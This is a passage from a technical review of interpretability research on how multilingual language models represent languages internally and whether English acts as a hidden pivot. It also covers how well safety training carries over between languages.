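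Adjusting one feature was often enough to change a grammatical property such as tense or number, and other grammatical properties rarely changed. This is evidence that the model uses the same representation of tense or number when it writes in different languages. For some properties, though, adjusting one feature often failed. The researchers also had to tune the feature values for particular properties and languages, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

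Even when two languages activate the same feature, its value in one may not work in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the written reasoning of five models solving MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

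They then replayed the reasoning and described each hidden state with 128 active features. Where a feature was active in two languages, they copied its value from one into the other and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the values are interchangeable, the probabilities should change very little.

They also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, using an objective that rewarded similar features for the same problem in every language. The table shows how many features the languages shared under the ordinary autoencoder, and how often swaps were less disruptive per feature with the second autoencoder.

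| Model | Active features shared by two languages | Layers where the second autoencoder made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |

The second autoencoder made the features of different languages more similar at nearly every layer, but it consistently made them more interchangeable only in the Qwen models. Similar activity alone therefore does not show that two languages use a feature in the same way.

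Gemma's high percentage is weak evidence of shared reasoning. At the Gemma layer where the researchers ran a control, values from a different maths problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language. Bogdanov and Huang explain that Gemma shares around 90% of its features regardless of the problem. Many of these features may be active on almost any text. Across all five models, values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different one in 12 of 14 comparisons, so the shared features usually carry some information about the problem.

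Llama's low percentage doesn't show that it reasons separately in each language either, because the researchers matched positions by their distance from the end of the reasoning. The English and Chinese texts may have reached different steps 200 tokens before the end. Brinkmann and colleagues pooled whole sentences, which avoids this problem and may be one reason they found much more sharing in a related Llama model.

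Among the most consistently shared features, Bogdanov and Huang found ones for end-of-sentence punctuation, phrases that introduce an answer, and the start of a new step. These features concern the layout of a solution more than its arithmetic, so the study is stronger evidence that languages share the structure of an explanation than that they share the calculation.

### Shared features that favour English

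A feature that every language uses can still point more towards English words than towards others. Leaving aside normalisation and the effect on later layers, a feature with activity $a_f$ and direction $d_f$ changes the score of word $w$ by

$$\Delta z_w = a_f\,(d_f \cdot u_w)$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Measures of overlap use only $a_f$, so they cannot detect a bias in the direction.

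Lindsey and colleagues found a bias toward English in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. Other languages relied more on additional features that each promote a particular meaning in a particular language. English quotation marks instead activated features that suppress other features, which would have lowered the score of "large" in English and raised it in languages such as French. English thus seems to be the model's default output language.

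The models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* show a similar default. Each language has a few late-layer features that are active on at least half of its tokens, and the dominant language has fewer of them than the others. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the ranking, but it usually reached first place only after further changes. So the late features help select the output language, and English depends on them less. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that removing English-specific features hardly affects how well a model predicts English text.

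A model that defaults to English at the output does not necessarily represent concepts in English. In the same study, the features specific to German, French, Arabic and Chinese overlapped more with one another (89%) than with the English ones, though the overlap with English grew with English's share of the training text. If English were the centre connecting the other languages, each should overlap with English at least as much as with the others.

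Two languages can share a circuit even when a separate model is trained on each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, studied two grammatical tasks in English and Chinese and found evidence that models, including those trained on a single language, use the same circuit for the same grammatical process. A Chinese-only model can't have learned its circuit from English text, so at least some of what languages share in a multilingual model may come from similarities between the languages themselves.

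Brinkmann and colleagues think the grammatical concepts they found in Llama are probably biased towards the way English handles them. One way to test this would be to look at distinctions that English lacks, such as the one Russian makes between light blue and dark blue, which have separate basic words. If an English-dominated model represented both colours with the same features and separated them only in its last layers, those features would follow the English division of colours, however many languages shared them.

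## Whether the measuring methods agree with one another

Researchers usually study one or two models with a single method, so when their results conflict, the cause could be the models or the methods. In August 2026, Bayazit and colleagues separated these causes by applying several methods, which they call probes, to the same hidden states. They tested up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 27 languages. The probes disagreed systematically, with decoding a state into words giving more English and comparing it with states from known languages more often giving the language of the text.

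### Decoding a state or locating it

Decoding probes use the output vocabulary. When a prompt has one right answer, researchers can use the logit lens to look up that answer in each language. Ordinary text has no such answer, so Bayazit and colleagues took hidden states from the middle of a text, decoded short continuations from each layer, and identified their language with a program called GlotLID. In one version they took the most probable token at each step, and in another they sampled five continuations and averaged the labels. A continuation decoded from a middle layer can be gibberish, but GlotLID still assigns it a language, so some labels are unreliable.

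Geometric probes don't use the vocabulary at all. Bayazit and colleagues took theirs from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*. It works in four steps, repeated for every layer:

1. Run texts in each candidate language through the model and save the hidden states.
2. Shrink the states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. The probe keeps enough directions to cover 98% of the variation.
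3. Describe each language's states as a Gaussian cloud, with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$.
4. For a new state, calculate how well it fits each cloud and convert the results into probabilities.

If $\tilde h$ is the new state after PCA and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, the probability of language $\ell$ is

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\tilde h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(\tilde h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

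The set of clouds is a Gaussian mixture model. Bayazit and colleagues fitted theirs on at most 100 texts per language.

### How the tuned lens can hide English

Bayazit and colleagues also used the tuned lens, which corrects a hidden state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_j$ and the vector $b_j$ to bring the probabilities decoded from layer $j$ as close as possible to the model's final ones. This correction is useful because the logit lens can be biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently favours some tokens over others. At most layers, its average token probabilities differ from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ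 by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens has much less of this bias, and the directions that most affect its output also tend to affect the model's own output.

The toy example with "flower" and 花 shows how the tuned lens could hide the English that Wendler and colleagues were looking for. Suppose the state has a third coordinate, which is 1 when the answer should be in Chinese and doesn't affect either token's score. Without correction, the state (0, 5, 1) still decodes as "flower" with a probability of 82%. But the model's final output is Chinese whenever the third coordinate is 1, so the tuned lens learns to add 3 to the language coordinate when it is. It therefore decodes (3, 5, 1) and gives 花 a probability of 89%. This correctly predicts a Chinese answer, but no longer shows that the uncorrected state was closer to the English word.

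A lens's output also depends on the language of the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies lenses of the same type, fitted on different languages, to identical hidden states. It mainly uses Jacobian lenses, which estimate how a change in a hidden state would affect the model's later output. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and German disagreed on up to 87% of prompts.

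These disagreements were often more about wording than meaning. He and colleagues decomposed the rows of the unembedding matrix into shared features and checked which feature contributed most to each lens's top token. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same feature contributed most for both the English and German lenses in 81% of prompts. The language of the top token can therefore come from the fitting text even when the meaning comes from the hidden state. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it has no fitting text. Bayazit and colleagues reduced it by fitting their tuned lenses on equal amounts of text in 27 languages.

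### Entropy, dominance, pivot rate and agreement

Each probe gives a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language. Bayazit and colleagues compared these probabilities using four measures. Entropy is low when one language has most of the probability and high when several languages share it:

$$H = -\sum_\ell q(\ell)\log_2 q(\ell)$$

Dominance is the probability of the top language, $D = \max_\ell q(\ell)$. A pivot occurs when the top language differs from the task language, and the pivot rate is the share of prompts where this happens. Agreement is the share of prompts where two probes have the same top language.

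As an invented example, suppose that a model is processing a Turkish question and that the candidate languages are English, Turkish and French.

| | Decoding probe | Geometric probe |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 1.18 bits |
| Dominance | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pivot | yes, to English | no |

The two probes have similar entropy and dominance, so they are about equally confident. But only the decoding probe detects a pivot, and the top language is English in the first column and Turkish in the second. A researcher who used only one probe would conclude that the model works in that probe's top language.

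Pivot rate and agreement depend only on the top language, which makes them sensitive to small differences. If one probe gives Turkish 51% and English 49%, and the other gives the reverse, the two probes count as disagreeing completely. When comparing training checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted only confident pivots, in which the top language had a probability of at least 60%.

### Results on the same hidden states

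The main comparison used 882 questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a multilingual test of regional knowledge. None of the questions was in English, but English was a candidate language for the probes.

The plain logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, most clearly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English at layers where the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but Bayazit and colleagues suggest that it may partly replace evidence from the intermediate layers with the final language, as Wendler and colleagues feared.

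The geometric probe gave different patterns in different models. The table orders four models by accuracy on INCLUDE, which Bayazit and colleagues use as a rough measure of how multilingual a model is.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Dominance under the geometric probe | Pivots under the geometric probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | falls sharply near the start, then recovers | to English and other languages |
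| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | high in nearly all layers | few confident ones (on a separate set of sentences) |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | falls sharply near the start, then recovers | a large but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | low until the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

Bayazit and colleagues interpret low dominance as a sign that the model is mixing languages. On that reading, mixing begins near the start in Llama-2 and Aya-23, whereas the decoding probes' results generally change much later. The disagreement does not follow a simple rule, since Aya-23 is more multilingual than Llama-2 but has a clear phase of English pivots even under the geometric probe.

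Results from OLMo-2 show why a clear language cluster is weak evidence against shared concepts. The model was trained on English text, and the geometric probe nearly always assigns the model's hidden states confidently to one language. Yet Körner and colleagues could move concepts between languages in the same model by averaging hidden states. Both results are possible if each state is the sum of a concept and a strong language marker, because the probe would detect the marker and later layers could still use the concept.

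The subject of the questions (science, social science, or arts and humanities) made little difference to the results. Instruction tuning also had little effect, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to push the estimates towards English. Raising the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 generally lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when probability is spread over more languages.

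Nobody has an independent record of which language a hidden state is in, so the comparison can't establish which probe is right. Bayazit and colleagues also ran no causal tests, but Qian and Scherrer compared the logit lens with patching on the same prompts. In Gemma-3-4B, both methods showed a shift towards English and other Latin-script output at layer 16.

### Why the geometric probe finds less English

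Part of the disagreement follows from how researchers fit the geometric probe. They fit the Turkish cloud at layer 16 to the model's states at that layer when it processes Turkish text. If a model turned every Turkish sentence into exactly the state for its English translation, the Turkish and English clouds would coincide, and the probe would split its probability evenly between them. If the model also added a small, constant marker for Turkish, and PCA kept it, the probe would assign Turkish a high probability even though the rest of the state was English. A low probability for English under this probe is weak evidence against an English pivot. By the same reasoning, the English pivots in Aya-23 are more informative. We would expect them if other languages' clouds overlap more with the English cloud than with each other, although an unusually broad English cloud could have the same effect.

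Shani and Basirat used the geometric probe to test whether one language mediates between the others. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through mGPT and a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each language, they calculated the average probability that the probe gave it on text in the other eight. These averages were close to zero in the first and last layers and around 0.1 in the middle ones. English was at about 0.10, and Hindi was the highest, reaching 0.20 in mGPT. They conclude that the middle layers contain a shared space with no dominant language.

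They call these scores modest, but a score of 0.1 is close to what complete mixing would produce. If the probe could not tell the nine languages apart, each would get a ninth of the probability, or 0.11. Their figures imply that in the middle layers, the correct language got an average of only about 0.16 in mGPT and 0.20 in BLOOM. Even so, the best-fitting language was correct for 41–93% of tokens, depending on the model and the language, compared with 11% for guessing. The probe could identify the language of most tokens, but usually without much confidence. Some of the overlap came from shared forms, since the tokens that fitted another language's cloud best were mostly punctuation, names, and words such as "club", which French borrowed from English. Neither model is English-dominated (English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text), so the result does not conflict with the English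 phase in Llama-2.

The overlap may also be an artefact of PCA. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models, including the same BLOOM model. In many of them, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation in the middle layers, so PCA discarded all the others. A classifier trained on the two directions PCA kept did about as well as guessing at identifying the language, while one trained on the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time. Most of the information about language was therefore in directions that the probe did not receive. Shani and Basirat's probe still did better than guessing on BLOOM, possibly because it also uses each cloud's spread, which these simple classifiers cannot.

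Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's state fitted the cloud of states from another language better than the cloud from its own language. They compared this with interlingual local overlap (ILO), which uses the full hidden state. ILO scores how widely the five nearest neighbours of each token's state are spread over other languages, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete mixing. The transfer score is a model's average accuracy in other languages after training on English examples of five tasks.

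| Model | Tokens that fit another language's cloud better | ILO | Directions kept by PCA | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 3% | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 3% | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 79% | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |

The cloud measure and ILO disagree about how much the multilingual model XGLM shares between languages. The cloud measure puts it no higher than OPT, which was trained mostly on English, while ILO puts it about level with BLOOM. The ILO result fits XGLM's transfer score much better.

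Bayazit and colleagues also used PCA with the 98% threshold, but on different models. If PCA left only a few directions in Apertus-8B, the geometric probe would spread its probability almost evenly. Dominance would then be low, and most pivots would go to languages other than English because there are more of them. Bayazit and colleagues found this pattern in the model's early and middle layers. The drop in dominance near the start of Llama-2 and Aya-23 could have the same cause. Counting the directions that PCA keeps at each layer would show whether these models mix languages there or whether the probe loses the information.

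### Similarity scores when all states point the same way

A few directions can account for nearly all the variation because hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. It also distorts the cosine, the most common measure of similarity. In an invented example, the states for two unrelated sentences are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate is the same for every sentence, and the other two hold the content. The cosine is

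$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9$$

although the sentences have no content in common. Subtracting the average state removes the shared coordinate, and the cosine of what remains is 0.

Even unrelated inputs can have high cosine similarity in real models. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared randomly paired programs in three models trained on code and found average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. A cosine of 0.9 between a French sentence and its English translation would therefore mean little without a comparison to unrelated sentences. Wu and colleagues made this comparison when testing the semantic hub, so a cone, in which all vectors point in similar directions, cannot alone explain their result.

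Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another. Across the 21 models Holmström and colleagues studied, CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 and hardly distinguished multilingual models from mostly English ones. Average neuron-wise correlation, which measures whether each dimension of the hidden state rises and falls in the same way across translated sentences, distinguished them better. It compares each dimension with its own average, so a constant shift in the states does not change the result.

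Holmström and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted transfer from English to other languages. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure and the transfer scores rank the models in the same order.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Also holds within model families |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | yes |
| Average neuron-wise correlation | 0.84 | no |
| Tokens that fit another language's cloud better | 0.52 | no |
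| CKA | 0.14 | no |

ILO is the best supported of the four. However, the models tested come from only five families, and good training data could raise both sharing and transfer. A high ILO, like feature overlap, doesn't show whether the shared space is neutral or close to English.

### Changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues also applied the geometric and decoding probes to ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. The two probes rarely agreed on the top language throughout training, and agreed least often in Apertus. In OLMo-2, dominance under the geometric probe was high from the first checkpoint. Under the decoding probe, it rose over roughly the first quarter of the token range, and confident pivots slowly became more common. Bayazit and colleagues take this to mean that OLMo-2 separates languages early but its states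 still decode with a bias toward English. In Apertus, dominance changed abruptly under both probes between about 20% and 40% of the token range, reaching about 0.9 in the late layers.

Holmström and colleagues found abrupt changes too. In a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, the share of tokens that fitted another language's cloud better rose from 13% to 79% between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. ILO jumped at the same time, so the change can't be only an artefact of PCA. Instruction tuning raised the same share from 21% to 84% in their smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. But ILO increased only from 0.25 to 0.37, and the number of directions kept by PCA fell from 20 to 2, so much of the apparent rise in sharing probably came from PCA keeping fewer directions. Instruction tuning had little effect on larger models, as Bayazit and colleagues also found.

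Patching and probing give different histories for Apertus and OLMo-2. When Körner and colleagues tested checkpoints of Apertus, moving averaged concepts between languages already worked at 210 billion training tokens and hardly improved afterwards. In OLMo-2, it improved over the course of training, perhaps because the training data contained only a small, incidental amount of text in other languages. Apertus could therefore use shared concepts well before its probe readings changed, while OLMo-2 got better at using them with no change in its geometric dominance. The patching tests had only English answers, and the probe readings changed mostly in late layers, where a model prepares its output. The abrupt change in Apertus may therefore reflect learning to choose an output language, after it had already learned to share concepts.

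## What the internal language changes in accuracy, reasoning and behaviour

Probes disagree about a model's latent language, but measuring it would still be useful if the result predicted something users notice, such as wrong answers. The "our country" questions showed one such link, but it had more to do with the facts a model has learned than with its hidden states.

### Whether a steady latent language improves accuracy

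*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests whether a model does better when its latent language stays the same from layer to layer. The researchers tried to disturb the latent language by inserting English, Japanese or Chinese text before each question. The text described a region's culture and history, included an instruction to act accordingly, and filled 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input. The main tests used small models: Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) and LLM-jp-3 (1.8 billion).

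Each setting had 2,000 questions, which asked for either a word's translation or a fact, such as the name of Japan's prime minister. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that had a single-token answer and that GPT-4o answered the same way when asked.

To measure steadiness, they applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers and labelled the resulting tokens with a language identifier. The score for a language $v$ is

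$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{l \in T_v} (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})\,\text{KL}_{l,l+1}}{\sum_{l \in T_v} (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})}$$

Here $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $\text{KL}_{l,l+1}$ measures how much the lens's probabilities change between layer $l$ and the next. $T_v$ contains the layers where the next layer's top language is not $v$. The model's overall score is the lowest of its scores for English, Japanese and Chinese, and a lower overall score means a steadier model. The language with the lowest score counts as the latent language.

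If steadiness improves accuracy, accuracy should fall as the score rises, with a correlation close to −1. The table shows the correlations for factual questions in English.

| Model | Accuracy | Inserted English text | Inserted Japanese text | Inserted Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | 9–22% | −0.97 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 | 25–33% | −0.25 | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 12–31% | +0.98 | +0.85 | +0.98 |

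On Japanese questions, LLM-jp-3's correlations were −0.82 with Japanese text and −0.83 with English text. The researchers conclude that a model does not always need a consistent latent language to perform well. They suggest that models adapt to the required language near the last layers, so inconsistency in earlier layers matters less.

The test is too weak to establish this. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 answered at most 2% of the Japanese and Chinese questions correctly, so accuracy barely varies in 8 of the 21 settings for factual questions. Each correlation also rests on only five points, one for each amount of inserted text, so it has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Outside the near-zero settings, only four correlations are that strong, two negative and two positive.

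The inserted text often did not change the latent language. On English questions, the latent language of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 was English whatever text came first. Gemma 3's accuracy still fell from 31% to 19% as the Japanese text grew longer. In LLM-jp-3, the correlation was strongest when English text came before English questions, although that text should disturb an English latent language least. Longer inputs alone may have made the readings less steady and the answers worse.

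The score averages the size of the changes in the lens's probabilities without counting how often the top language switches. If the probabilities change by 0.1 at every layer, the score is 0.1 whether the top language switches once or ten times. The latent language can therefore change even when the score is low.

### Answers that form before the model writes them

Reasoning models sometimes have the answer before they finish writing out their working. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 11 languages. It tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of open reasoning models, on the school maths test MGSM and on translations of AIME, a much harder American competition. A short prefix made the models write their reasoning in the language of the question.

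The researchers cut the written reasoning off after a fraction $r$ of its sentences and asked for the answer immediately. Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy at that point, and $g(r)$ the share of correct answers that had already appeared in the visible text. Their latent reasoning score is

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

The score is high when a model often answers correctly before it has written the answer down. These are the scores on MGSM:

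| Model size | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 32B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Larger models scored higher in every language, and the Swahili score rose from about a fifth of the English score to more than half. No score was above 0.06 on the competition problems, so these models rarely reached an answer to a hard problem before writing it.

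MGSM is a public test, so the models may have memorised some answers. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one number in each problem that a model had solved without written reasoning, which should change the answer. Again without written reasoning, the 32B model gave the old answer within ten attempts for 27–47% of the problems, depending on the language. About a tenth of the edits did not change the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model still solved 76–91% of them. Memorisation therefore explains some of the early answers, but probably not most.

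To see whether a model reaches an answer in the same way in different languages, the researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers. Each model's curves were very similar in all 11 languages. This suggests a shared process but does not show that the process relies on English, because the answers are numbers and look the same in every language.

At each cut-off point, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the state for the English version of the problem. German, Russian and Chinese states were closer to the English ones than Japanese or Telugu states were. German states stayed close even when the model's answer was wrong, whereas Thai states were closer when the answer was right. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning in well-resourced languages follows an English-centred path.

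As with the steering results, a neutral space could produce the same ranking if the model maps German and Chinese into it more accurately than Telugu. The researchers compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, but that average includes languages such as Telugu and Swahili, which would lower it even if the space had no centre. Comparing English with one other strong language at a time would be more informative. Chinese is the obvious candidate, since *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* estimates that it makes up 16.2% of the training text of Qwen2.5, the family these models were built from.

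A low latent reasoning score can also mean that a model writes its answer early. Nemotron-32B, which comes from the same base model but went through reinforcement learning, often states the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then keeps checking it. Its score is therefore only 0.11 in English, below its 0.18 in Swahili, although it is far more accurate in English at the same cut-off points. This makes scores hard to compare between models that write their answers at different points in their reasoning.

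### Writing the reasoning in another language

The language of the written reasoning has a clearer effect on accuracy. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* tested models on MGSM problems in 11 languages. Six examples with solutions in English, Chinese or Japanese preceded each problem, and the models reasoned in the language of those solutions. The table gives the models' average accuracy and the estimated make-up of their training text. Most of these estimates come from a smaller model in the same series.

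| Model | Training text: English / Chinese / Japanese | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% / 2.6% / 1.8% | 66.2% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.9% / 3.1% / 1.1% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% / 22.8% / 0.4% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.7% / 16.2% / 0.8% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 68.8% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 73.7% / 2.0% / 21.3% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
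| LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 63.4% / 0.1% / 36.4% | 43.7% | 38.6% | 49.2% |

LLM-jp-3.1 was most accurate when it reasoned in Japanese, even on English questions, where its accuracy was 77.6% with Japanese reasoning and 57.2% with English reasoning. The researchers conclude that models can reason best in a language that is frequent in their training text. It need not be the most frequent one, since English is estimated to be much more common than Japanese in LLM-jp-3's training text and much more common than Chinese in Qwen2.5's.

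Training a model further on text in a language does not always make it reason well in that language. ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on about 70 billion additional Japanese tokens, averaged 80.0% when reasoning in English and only 46.5% in Japanese. All the models in this comparison were also instruction-tuned, and the tuning examples may matter as much as the original mix of languages.

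Users may want to read a model's reasoning in their own language, but making the model reason in that language can lower its accuracy. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models, including models from the same DeepSeek family. The 32B model nearly always wrote in English when asked to reason about competition problems in French, and mostly in Chinese when asked for Japanese. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would think in that language.

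| Test (32B DeepSeek model) | Reasoning in the requested language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| MGSM (school maths) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The 32B model lost accuracy only on the harder tests, and on MGSM it already used the requested language most of the time. Qi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in Thai or Telugu nearly every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but was less accurate than before. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly.

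These results don't show what the hidden states are like. A model with a fully neutral concept space could still reason badly in Telugu because it had seen few worked solutions in Telugu, or because it made a mistake in one written step and relied on it in the next. A model with English-like hidden states could reason well in Japanese if it translated accurately in both directions. Qi and colleagues did not test whether the models use their written reasoning to reach the answer.

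LLM-jp-3.1's results are weak evidence for the training-mix account, because they could come either from a model whose middle layers favour Japanese or from one with neutral middle layers and good Japanese examples in its instruction tuning.

### Training in English and behaviour in other languages

If each language had its own concept space, training a model only on English examples should hardly change its behaviour in other languages. If the model literally translates into English, the effects of that training should carry over almost fully to any language it understands well. The same should be true if the space is neutral, but training in Spanish or Hindi should then work about as well as training in English. If the space is biased towards English, the effects should carry over only partly, and less to languages whose states lie further from the English ones. The training-mix account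 predicts that training in the model's dominant language carries over best.

The best-documented case comes from older work on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, using 24,576 English prompts with one of each. They then had each model continue prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and counted how many prompts received at least one toxic continuation.

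| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, possibly because the training method adjusted only a small number of parameters, equal to less than 2% of each model's total. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

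The researchers traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons, which they found using English text. Some of these neurons promote related words in several languages. One raises the scores of words for "woman" or "girl" in English, German, Dutch and Russian. Reducing the activity of all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had suppressed the same neurons. These results are good evidence that the languages share components, and they rule out fully separate spaces, at least for this behaviour.

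mGPT showed no English phase under the logit lens, so this does not seem to require English as a model's latent language and is not evidence for an English-centred space.

Li and colleagues also measured how well mGPT's hidden states match sentences with their English translations. Languages with better matches had larger drops in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. This is consistent with a concept space biased towards English, but also with a neutral space into which the model maps some languages less accurately. Hindi, Korean and Czech were among the languages with the least training text in mGPT. Because the researchers trained only on English examples, they could not check whether Spanish or Hindi examples would have carried over to other languages equally well.

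How well safety training carries over to other languages also depends on the behaviour being trained. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. If models translated everything into English before deciding what to do, it would be hard to explain why training against toxicity carries over well and refusal training does not. Training against toxicity may carry over more easily because toxicity depends more on individual words, whereas refusing a request requires the model to recognise what the user wants.

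*One Anchor for All* (2026) presents a way to make safety training carry over better between languages in models that process images as well as text. The method updates only the neurons that matter for safety across languages. Training these neurons on English data alone made the models safer in other languages too. But the researchers had used other languages to select the neurons, so the result does not show what ordinary English-only training would do.

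*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a similar method that trains only the pathways languages share, and reports that it improves safety in a language left out of the training. The researchers conclude that which parameters they changed mattered more than how many. Because the training was not limited to English, this result too is evidence for shared components but little evidence about whether English has a special role.

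*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tests carry-over from other languages into English. The researchers trained models on one language and then on English, and tested whether they had learned that grammar depends on sentence structure and not just on word order. The English text fitted both rules, so the models could learn which was right only from the earlier language. Models given clear examples in the earlier language were more accurate in English than models whose earlier training was equally ambiguous. The gain was 5.5 percentage points when the earlier language was also English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

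The differences between the last three are small, and the researchers trained each version only three times. Still, carry-over seems to weaken as languages become less similar, even in these models, which learned German, Russian or Japanese before English and so could not have learned the rule through an English-centred space. The weaker effect of English toxicity training on Hindi and Korean may also come partly from how different those languages are from English.
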